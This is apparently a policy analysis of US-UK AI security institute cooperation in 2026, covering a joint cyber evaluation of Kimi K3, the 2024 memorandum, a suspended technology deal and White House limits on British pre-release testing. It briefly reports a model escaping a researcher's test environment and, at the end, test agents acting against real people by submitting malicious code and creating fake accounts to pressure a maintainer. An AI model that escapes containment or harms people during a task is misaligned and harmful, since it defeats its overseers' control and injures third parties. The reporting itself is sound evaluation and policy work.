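Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had for the first time topped a ranking for building web pages and was at or near the frontier on other tests. Sacks blamed American efforts to regulate AI.

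The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and updated it on 12 August. They called it preliminary and reported that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading American models on cyber tasks but above GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for such tasks in June (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The assessment came out a month after the reported pause on CAISI's public reports.

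#### Attacks on a browser engine

The first test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that CAISI had also used to test GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed, it has 41 tasks, and models earn marks for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", in which an attacker can run any program on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4%, and the leading American models 76.2% on average. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), the American models achieved it on 20. UK AISI / CAISI confirm both counts, but the 20 is an average, so some American models may have done considerably better or worse.

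The difference is too large to be chance. A model with a true success rate of 7% on tasks of this kind would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty. The exact percentages are less reliable. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2, published the same month, gave that model a slightly lower score on the same benchmark, and gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a score well below the American average in the joint comparison. The joint comparison may have used different settings or stronger American models, so it is safest to compare scores only within one exercise.

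#### The simulated company

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that the UK institute had already used to test other models. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal passwords and move from one computer to the next until it can take the data at the end.

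Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5, which matches the figures in the press. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so a model that reaches step 17 is not really halfway through.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had also completed it in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

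A success rate of one in ten sounds low, but attackers can try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* = 0.1, a model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. If *p* = 0.7, the chance passes 90% after two attempts. In a real network, though, every failed attempt risks alerting the defenders. The simulation had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that a way through existed. Ten attempts are also far too few to measure *p* well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

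#### What the comparison leaves out

The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results therefore show that the best American models are better at hacking, but not that they would give an ordinary criminal more help. Someone without special access may get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

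The institutes did not name the American models. They also ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, because of how Moonshot hosted it. They do not elaborate, but the weights were not yet public, so the testers could not run the model on their own computers, and they may have been reluctant to send secret test material to someone else's. Because of the limited testing, the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models, which draw on several kinds of task.

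#### Did the test draw out too little?

Critics of the result can argue that the institutes did too little "elicitation" for Kimi K3, meaning too little work to get the best performance out of the model. They can cite UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published a week before the joint assessment, which says that the institute's set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do because it had not tuned its methods to them.

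The token limit is the most plausible explanation. A model that writes long chains of reasoning reaches the limit sooner, so the same limit can restrict it more than other models. The UK AI Security Institute had found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. The same number of tokens also costs more with some models than with others. At list prices, a full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude.

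The objection is weaker for ExploitBench, where better prompts or more tokens would have to raise the number of full exploits from zero to about 20 to close the gap. The evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the best American models in July 2026 is strong, but the size of the gap is much less certain. For The Last Ones, even the cause of the gap is hard to know. UK AISI notes that when a model stalls in this test, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long task. Better software around the model could help with the second problem, and anyone who downloads the weights can build such software.

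The UK institute had planned to settle some of this by testing Kimi K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public. It announced this on 17 July, but its list of posts up to 26 October contains no such test. The joint assessment thus came out sooner than the UK institute had planned, but in a more limited form, and it remains the institutes' main public statement on the model.

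#### How people used the result

Shen presented the assessment as a challenge to anxiety in Washington about Chinese AI. The assessment is evidence against the idea that Kimi K3 had caught up in every area, but Sacks wrote about coding and general ability, which the institutes did not test.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* linked the result to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few good examples of hacking to learn from and might be weak at it. This explanation is far from proven. Moonshot might instead have put less effort into hacking than into coding, which would produce the same scores.

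Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the clearest use of the assessment by a politician in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and asked how the Commerce Department would prevent incidents with future Chinese models. He connected this finding to reports that the model had escaped from an outside researcher's test environment in August. He did not quote the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models. Sacks's alarm and Khanna's concern about safeguards can both be reasonable, but the assessment supports Khanna's concern much better.

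Khanna also objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the White House had told it to study in the AI Action Plan. The joint assessment covers neither topic, which is unsurprising given the British institute's remit.

The findings on ability also soon became outdated. In October Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material on hacking from its training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot may have been responding to criticism of Kimi K3's safeguards, though nothing shows that the institutes' assessment in particular led to the removal.

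### Has there been another joint report before a release?

The institutes have published one joint evaluation since the renamings, of Kimi K3, and they published it after the model's release. They have apparently not tested any model together before its release in that time. The AI Security Institute's list of posts runs to late October 2026, and the last joint pre-deployment report on it is the one on o1 from December 2024. Later posts on American models, such as those on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, describe only the British institute's work.

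The Kimi K3 assessment did come out four days before the planned publication of the model's weights. A developer can withdraw or restrict a model it hosts, but not copies that people have already downloaded. The institutes were in time to warn the public, and in principle Moonshot could have changed its plans. But the institutes do not mention any contact with the company, and it went on to publish the weights.

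The two institutes clearly continued to test unreleased models separately. Anthropic's account of Opus 4 and 4.1 is the best evidence that both examined the same models before release. ChatGPT Agent is a less clear case, because CAISI had early access but attacked the released product. It is harder to tell which models both institutes tested in 2026, because Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both among its outside evaluators without linking them to particular models, and CAISI has published little about the unreleased models it tested.

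The renamings probably did not end the joint reports. The second and last report appeared a month before Trump took office, and the US was already missing from the network's exercise in early February, before either institute changed its name. The change of administration and the departure of US AISI's director fit the timing better. The companies may also have preferred a different arrangement. OpenAI wrote that continuing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", the kind described in both 2024 reports.

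### From joint reports to parallel tests

OpenAI has a point, because a tester who works with a company for months can attack a safeguard, see the repair and attack it again. The teams of 2024 had a short period with each model and then wrote up their findings. The work at OpenAI and Anthropic led to changes in widely used products, whose users benefit more from a repaired safeguard than from a published table of scores.

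OpenAI also has an interest in the arrangement, because it lets the company decide what the public learns. In 2024 the governments published two joint reports that gave scores for named models, some of them unflattering. In September 2025 the companies described the weaknesses themselves, and the governments linked to their accounts. The testers may know how much risk remained after the repairs, but they haven't said so publicly. A company that had repaired less would have had less reason to publish an account.

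Evaluators have to keep some details secret, because a full description of a jailbreak helps attackers, but governments can publish a success rate or a list of subjects without the method. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute argued to the network in July 2026 that evaluators should be as open as they can while withholding dangerous details. In 2024, the US and UK institutes published results on safeguards without explaining how to defeat them.

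Parallel testing also removes a public check on the testers, because readers can no longer compare two sets of figures for the same model. The institutes' joint work on methods suggests that they still compare results and settings in private, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

Parallel tests keep one advantage of the 2024 arrangement, the chance to fix a problem before release, but only as long as both institutes have early access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* stressed the value of that access in September 2026, when the UK institute lost it for one of Anthropic's models.

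Joint work on a Chinese model avoids most of these difficulties. The institutes can do it without an agreement with the developer and without revealing secrets of the American companies whose goodwill they both depend on. It fits both institutes' mandates, and it comes closer than the 2024 reports did to the memorandum's one countable promise, a joint test on a publicly accessible model. The assessment of Kimi K3 came a week after the model's release, which shows that the two teams could still work together fast, even though CAISI's director had resigned only days before.

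But the testers lose their influence over the product. They could tell OpenAI about a flaw and see it fixed the next day, while for Kimi K3 they could only publish their findings. The joint assessment also puts the British institute's name on a comparison by country, which the institute had avoided in its own reports. It includes a chart of the best American and Chinese models over time, which is how CAISI usually presents its results. The comparison was fair on the evidence, and the British had good security reasons to test the model. Still, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is the only one the two governments have jointly assessed by name since the renamings, and the same assessment reports the American models only as an average, without naming them.

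## Does the 2024 memorandum still govern the cooperation?

The memorandum has probably not ended, but there is little evidence that it still governs anything. Neither government appears to have withdrawn from it, and no later text openly replaces it. Since June 2025, however, neither government seems to have cited it in public, even when announcing the kind of work it describes. A newer agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, covers the same two institutes. The US suspended that deal after three months, but the institutes kept working together.

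### What a memorandum binds a government to

Governments generally use a memorandum of understanding to record what they plan to do together without making it a legal duty. A government that ignores an ordinary memorandum risks only its reputation and its partner's goodwill, whereas breaking a treaty violates international law. A document titled a memorandum can still be a treaty if both sides meant it to be legally binding.

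Many recent agreements state explicitly that they are not legally binding. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2026), an AI agreement with Ukraine, says that it reflects the two governments' "shared political intent" and creates no legally binding obligations. The Technology Prosperity Deal, itself a memorandum, has a similar disclaimer. The public summary of the 2024 memorandum doesn't, though its wording makes it unlikely that the memorandum is binding.

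Some memorandums expire after a set term. The British government's agreement with Google DeepMind, for example, runs for 36 months, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). A government can also withdraw from a memorandum, usually by giving written notice, or the two sides can agree to replace it. A memorandum may also fall into disuse if officials stop acting on it without formally ending it.

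The summary of the 2024 memorandum gives no expiry date. In the memorandum, the partners promised to keep looking for new ways to work together "on an ongoing basis", in the UK government's words, which sounds open-ended. The renamings should not have ended it, because the governments signed it, not the institutes, and both institutes carried on under their new names. The changes of government in London and Washington should not have ended it either, although a new government can easily drop its predecessor's non-binding promise.

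The UK government still had the summary online in January 2026, with no withdrawal notice. It was labelled as dating from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, but the government's website routinely labels old pages this way. The US Department of Commerce still had its 2024 press release online in December 2025. These pages suggest that neither side had publicly renounced the memorandum, but they are weak evidence that anyone was using it, since governments leave old pages online for years.

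### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed the deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to the UK. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* mentions the institutes in one clause, the last in a list of AI projects that also includes medical research, space exploration and exports of chips and data centres.

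The clause's stated aim is "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and the UK institute towards a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would develop best practices in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), try to better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

| | 2024 memorandum (public summary) | Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 |
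|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI safety | "Secure AI innovation" |
| Testing methods | A shared approach, including infrastructure and procedures | Best practices in measurement and standards |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | None promised |
| Research | Joint technical research on AI safety | Better understanding of advanced models' abilities |
| Staff | "Explore" exchanges | Exchange talent |
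| Information | Share it across all activities, within law and contracts | Not in the clause |
| Other countries | Build similar partnerships; work on international standards | Not in the clause |
| How to end it | Not public | Written notice; 180 days if the two sides can't agree on a date |

The deal makes firmer commitments than the memorandum on staff and vaguer ones on almost everything else. A joint test would fit under "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities", but an institute could satisfy that clause without running one. The deal also drops the promise to share information, which is more significant because information is what each institute most needs from the other.

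In the signed text, the British agreed only to "advancing" the partnership, but the White House press release, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" it. "Refocuses" suggests that the Americans saw the deal as a change of purpose, which would fit with Lutnick's dislike of the old institute's agenda.

CAISI evidently drew on the deal's text when it described its continuing work with the UK institute a week after the signing. The wording was almost the same, but CAISI left out the exchange of talent and did not mention the memorandum.

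### Why the US suspended the deal

The technology deal was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement the two governments had reached in May 2025. This condition gave Washington an easy way to pressure London. In mid-December US officials confirmed that they had suspended the technology deal, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, cited the section containing this condition, according to ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*.

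The dispute was about trade and regulation, not testing AI models. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) attributes it to American concerns about Britain's digital regulation and food standards. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) adds rules on industrial goods. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports British complaints that the Americans had pushed for trade concessions outside technology.

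It is doubtful that the deal ever became operative. If trade progress was never substantive enough, the US strictly had nothing to suspend and did not need to give notice of withdrawal. The governments had intended to set up a working group of ministers within six months of the deal becoming operative. If the deal had become operative on the day it was signed, the group would have been due by 18 March 2026. Members of Parliament asked about the group's progress that spring. Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) records that in April the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned talks on "future governance and delivery timelines". In June the government referred only to ministerial discussions with the Americans, according to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). The group probably did not exist by then.

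#### The effect on the institutes

No official seems to have said that the suspension changed anything for the institutes. On 16 December, a member of the House of Lords asked what the suspension meant for cooperation on AI and other advanced technologies. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government on 2 January. She gave recent progress on quantum research and fusion as examples of cooperation and did not mention AI testing, according to Parallel Parliament. When a member of the Commons asked about the suspension later that month, Narayan did not confirm it and said only that the UK looked forward to "resuming work", according to Parallel Parliament.

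The institutes' joint work is better evidence. They published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the deal was still unresolved, and cited neither the deal nor the memorandum as its basis. They would have been unlikely to publish a joint report on both their websites if the suspension had been meant to stop them from working together. The suspension most likely didn't affect their cooperation, because they had been working together before the deal existed and the deal gave them no money.

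#### Where the deal stands now

Talks on the US-UK tech prosperity deal resumed in February 2026, at first mostly about civil nuclear energy and fusion (Miller, 2026, *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion*). Eight months later, Kirkwood still called the revival partial and the deal's future uncertain (2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

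The main obstacles by then were Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. The US had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. In August Andy Burnham's government reportedly said it was willing to discuss the tax, though Kirkwood cites a report that the government wanted a global solution to replace the tax. The only known agreement between the two governments that refers to CAISI by name therefore depends largely on a dispute about tax and online content.

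The US and UK governments can still reach agreements on AI. In September 2026 they announced a partnership between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's main AI office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership covers military systems and infrastructure protection, and does not appear to involve the institutes.

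### What the UK signed with Australia and Germany

The UK institute was also making new agreements with other countries. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from the institute, which had just tested Claude Mythos Preview.

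Narayan signed a memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two countries' institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, study new risks and develop best practice for testing. It gives special attention to cyberattacks and the use of AI to defend against them. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists support for the international network, and says Australia was still setting up its institute.

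The British press release also promised to "open the door to staff exchanges", which the Australian overview leaves out. In 2024, the American press release similarly promised more on staff than the summary of the memorandum did. Ministers seem quicker to announce staff exchanges than officials are to commit to them.

The agreement with Germany, which the AI Security Institute published on 30 June, is a joint statement, not a memorandum. The two countries will share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The statement supports a science partnership under a friendship treaty that the two countries signed in 2025, so it has a firmer political framework than the American memorandum appears to have. It also respects the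 powers of the EU's AI Office and leaves both countries free to work with other partners.

Neither text commits the institutes to a joint test, so both require less of them than the 2024 memorandum did. Both cover "safety" as well as "security", so the memorandum's title would not have given the UK government a reason to abandon it.

### In force, replaced or forgotten?

The memorandum is plausibly still in force and in use. Nobody has publicly ended it, its summary contains no end date, and the institutes have continued to do several of the things it lists. In September 2025 UK AISI said it was excited to continue its work with CAISI, and in July 2026 the two published a joint test. This work is consistent with the memorandum but doesn't show that the memorandum still governs it, because two government bodies that test the same models would probably share methods and results without a memorandum.

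Officials' silence is weak evidence that the memorandum is not in active use. No parliamentary answer after June 2025 appears to mention it, but the known questions were about the newer deal. Since April 2024, no title or summary in the AI Security Institute's list of posts has mentioned the memorandum, but none has mentioned the Technology Prosperity Deal either, so the institute may just not write much about diplomatic documents with the US. It did announce the Australian and German agreements, but those were new.

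The 2025 deal probably did not replace the memorandum, although it covers the same partners and much of the same work, the White House said it "refocuses" their partnership, and CAISI quickly adopted its wording. The deal does not mention the memorandum, and it is not clear that it has come into effect. Under its terms, nothing in it is "intended to alter or affect any existing agreements" between the two governments. A lawyer could object that "agreements" here means binding ones, in which case the sentence would not protect the memorandum. But it would not cancel the memorandum either, and governments that want to replace a memorandum usually say so.

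If the deal did replace the memorandum in September 2025, the suspension in December left the institutes with no working agreement, but they still published a joint test seven months later. In that case too, working contacts kept the cooperation going.

The remaining reading, that the memorandum is formally in effect but the cooperation depends on those contacts, fits the evidence best. It explains why the work continued through two renamings, a suspended deal and long gaps in CAISI's leadership, and why nobody cites a founding document. But outsiders can't see how the institutes use the memorandum internally. Officials often need some written basis before they send confidential material to a foreign government, and the memorandum may still serve that purpose. The full text, or a direct answer to a question in Parliament, would help settle this.

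### The 2024 commitments, one by one

These marks cover the whole period from April 2024. They are based on public information, so an institute may have done more than its marks reflect.

| Commitment | Main public evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Corrected scoring in the 2024 pilot; paper on reading agents' records; CAISI's use of British software | Partly met |
| A joint test on a public model | Kimi K3, July 2026; arguably Llama 3.1 in 2024 | Met |
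| Technical research | Joint papers on agent hijacking and on analysing tests | Met |
| Staff exchanges | A second promise in 2025, but no known exchange | Without public evidence |
| Information | Joint reports; tests "in partnership" at OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly met |
| Partnerships with other countries | The international network; British agreements with Canada, Australia and Germany | Met |
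| International standards | The network's best-practice document of July 2026 | Partly met |

It is hard to say whether the institutes have shared methods. They use some of the same tools and have written about method together, but they have never published the common approach to evaluation that the governments described. Their separate tests at OpenAI in 2025 look more like a division of labour than a shared method, though that may well have been the better use of their time.

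The second half of the research commitment was to bring the two governments' policies on AI safety and security closer together. The joint papers satisfy the first half, but the governments' policies have if anything moved apart. The UK's institute funds research on loss of control, while the US has dropped the word "safety" from the language its testing body uses.

On a generous reading, the governments have kept their 2024 promise to "explore" staff exchanges, since they must have discussed the idea to put it in the 2025 deal. But the promise was meant to lead to actual exchanges.

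The commitment to share information came under the most strain and is the hardest to judge, because most of the sharing would be secret. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them. The White House had reversed course by mid-October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its request did not clearly break the memorandum's published terms, because the summary covers information the institutes share with each other, but not what companies share with the British.

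The UK has done most of the work on partnerships with other countries. Within weeks of signing the memorandum, it reached an agreement with Canada, set out in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*. The US has contributed mainly through the network, where it remains a member but is not listed as a participant in either of the two testing exercises of 2025.

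The two governments have not produced an international standard for AI safety testing. The network's document is voluntary guidance on one type of test, and the American draft it is based on is also voluntary.

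## What happened when the White House put US testing first in 2026?

In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. The public summary of the 2024 memorandum does not cover this situation. That summer, the Trump administration had set up its own system of early access to new models and had pressed two developers to limit who could use their models. Many of the accounts come from anonymous officials, so the table includes the kind of evidence behind each step.

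| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on early government access to new models | Published order |
| June | CAISI has to pause its public reports | Press reports |
| Mid-June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department directive | The withdrawal itself; press accounts of the directive |
| 25 June | The White House asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Unnamed sources; a leaked company memo |
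| Early August | The administration completes its testing framework | Unnamed officials; no published text |
| 1 September | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| 24 September | Politico reports the request to hold models back from the UK institute | Two unnamed sources; a British official the next day |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed course | One newspaper's report |

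### The order of June 2026

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's cybersecurity policy office, was working on the plan before Trump signed the order. In May it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a draft that would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. The draft then gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

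The order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for early access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA administers the tests, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) by Ropes & Gray, another law firm.

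CAISI, the British institute's usual counterpart, was not one of the three lead agencies and had become a junior participant in the American tests that mattered most for cybersecurity. It could still contribute through its parent agency, NIST, which has work to do under the order, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). BGR notes that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies consult.

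The order left early access voluntary. It expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance system, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A developer could therefore legally decline to take part, or share its model with anyone it liked in the meantime.

The order's timetable mattered to the British as much as its legal force. BGR describes the 30 days as a period before the developer gives early access to "other trusted partners". If the UK institute counted as one of these partners, it would have to wait for the American agencies to finish. A tester that has to wait can easily lose its whole chance to influence a model, since developers are often in a hurry to release and may not add a second month for a foreign government. If the institute did not count as a partner, the timetable did not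 apply to it, and developers could keep sending it models as before.

#### The pause on CAISI's reports

The press also reported in June that CAISI had been instructed to pause its public reports. In July, CAISI nevertheless published its own assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute. No official appears to have explained how these fitted with the pause.

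The most likely explanation is that the pause applied only to American models, or that officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. Both July reports covered Chinese open-weight models and found them behind the best American models on cyber tasks. Publishing these results revealed no American company's secrets and suited an administration that wanted to show American AI in the lead. Withholding the Kimi K3 results would have achieved little anyway, because the UK institute had also tested the model and could have published alone. The pause might instead have ended by July, but that fits less well with the Associated Press's report in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

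### Limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models

In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive about its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department worried that users could get around the models' guardrails, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This is broader than a ban on exports to particular countries because it also covers foreigners who live and work in the US.

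Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Anthropic did not try to exclude only foreigners, perhaps because a company with millions of customers can't readily check their nationality.

The restrictions were temporary, and Anthropic later restored access. The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the ban either had ended by then or did not apply to government testers. Either way, American developers had seen that the government could shut off a finished product at short notice.

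OpenAI was next, on 25 June. A source told CNN that the White House had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and Gold reports that OpenAI agreed. The source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

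At a briefing that Friday, OpenAI's executives said the voluntary framework in Trump's order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The White House was therefore arranging releases case by case, without a published procedure.

Quartz (2026) quotes a White House official who said that the government did not approve releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

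The official was probably right about the law, at least for OpenAI, which received a request and accepted it. But the request came two weeks after the government had used a directive to force a competitor's best models off the market. After that, few companies would test whether a request was really voluntary, and companies faced the same pressure in September, when the White House made a request about the British.

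### The framework that nobody published

On 4 August, administration officials met technology companies to settle the review process. It would apply only to closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The sources for this declined to be named because the meeting was private. Giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that there were four sources, three of whom described the limit to closed models.

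An official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the White House had still not released it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA has good reason to keep its tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the framework is a procedure, and the government could have published at least its outline without revealing any test.

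The secrecy makes the events of September harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether the framework contains a rule about foreign testers. ONCD may have been applying such a rule or improvising when it approached the developers.

The American review covered only closed models, so it also excluded Chinese open-weight models. They were the only models on which the two institutes had published a joint result since 2024, so the institutes' joint work on them did not depend on the new framework.

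### The request to hold models back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the model has relaxed safeguards and only approved partners can use it. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

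On 9 September, the Financial Times reported that the UK institute had not received the model for testing before its release, although similar bodies in the US had. Jones writes that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it did not have access to the model, so this part of the story does not depend on anonymous sources.

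On 24 September, Politico reported the wider request, in which ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan records that neither company would comment and that the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

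ONCD requested a delay, though later accounts often called the request a ban or an order. When ONCD made the request is unclear. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would date the request to before 1 September. Anthropic's announcement fits this, because the company was already discussing foreign access with the government when it launched the model. But Anthropic could also have learned from the June export directive to ask the government before offering foreign access.

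#### The reasons officials gave

The senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The second was that the developers are American and the White House had treated "every new frontier model" this way, as Stan reports.

The security argument has some force for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because a government would reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. The argument is weaker for withholding the model from the UK institute, which belongs to a close intelligence partner and had spent more than two years testing models of this kind. A British test might also have found problems that the American agencies had missed.

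The official's claim about policy is doubtful if it covers more than a few months. In 2025 both institutes had early access to Anthropic's models over the same period, and the UK institute worked on GPT-5's safeguards for months before the model's release. The official may have meant the policy that followed the June order.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in early September, according to Jones, who adds that OpenAI put the model's cyber ability in its "critical" class. This fits a policy of American testing first if the US agencies had already finished testing Astra. It also shows that the British still had access to at least one of the most capable American models in early September.

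#### What was the "second time"?

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The ITPro article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model for testing. The first model was Mythos 5.1, and the second must be Opus 5.5.

The evidence for the second case is much thinner. ITPro inferred it from Politico's report of a general request, and neither company had answered ITPro's questions by publication. ITPro's headline claims only that the companies "could" withhold models. Stan, writing the same day, reports that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but gives Mythos 5.1 as the only example. The safest count is therefore one confirmed case and one probable one. It is not known whether OpenAI withheld Sol and Luna from the institute.

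### Did the British institute's own accident play a part?

The UK institute had given American officials a possible reason for caution. On 28 July its security team discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, agents submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

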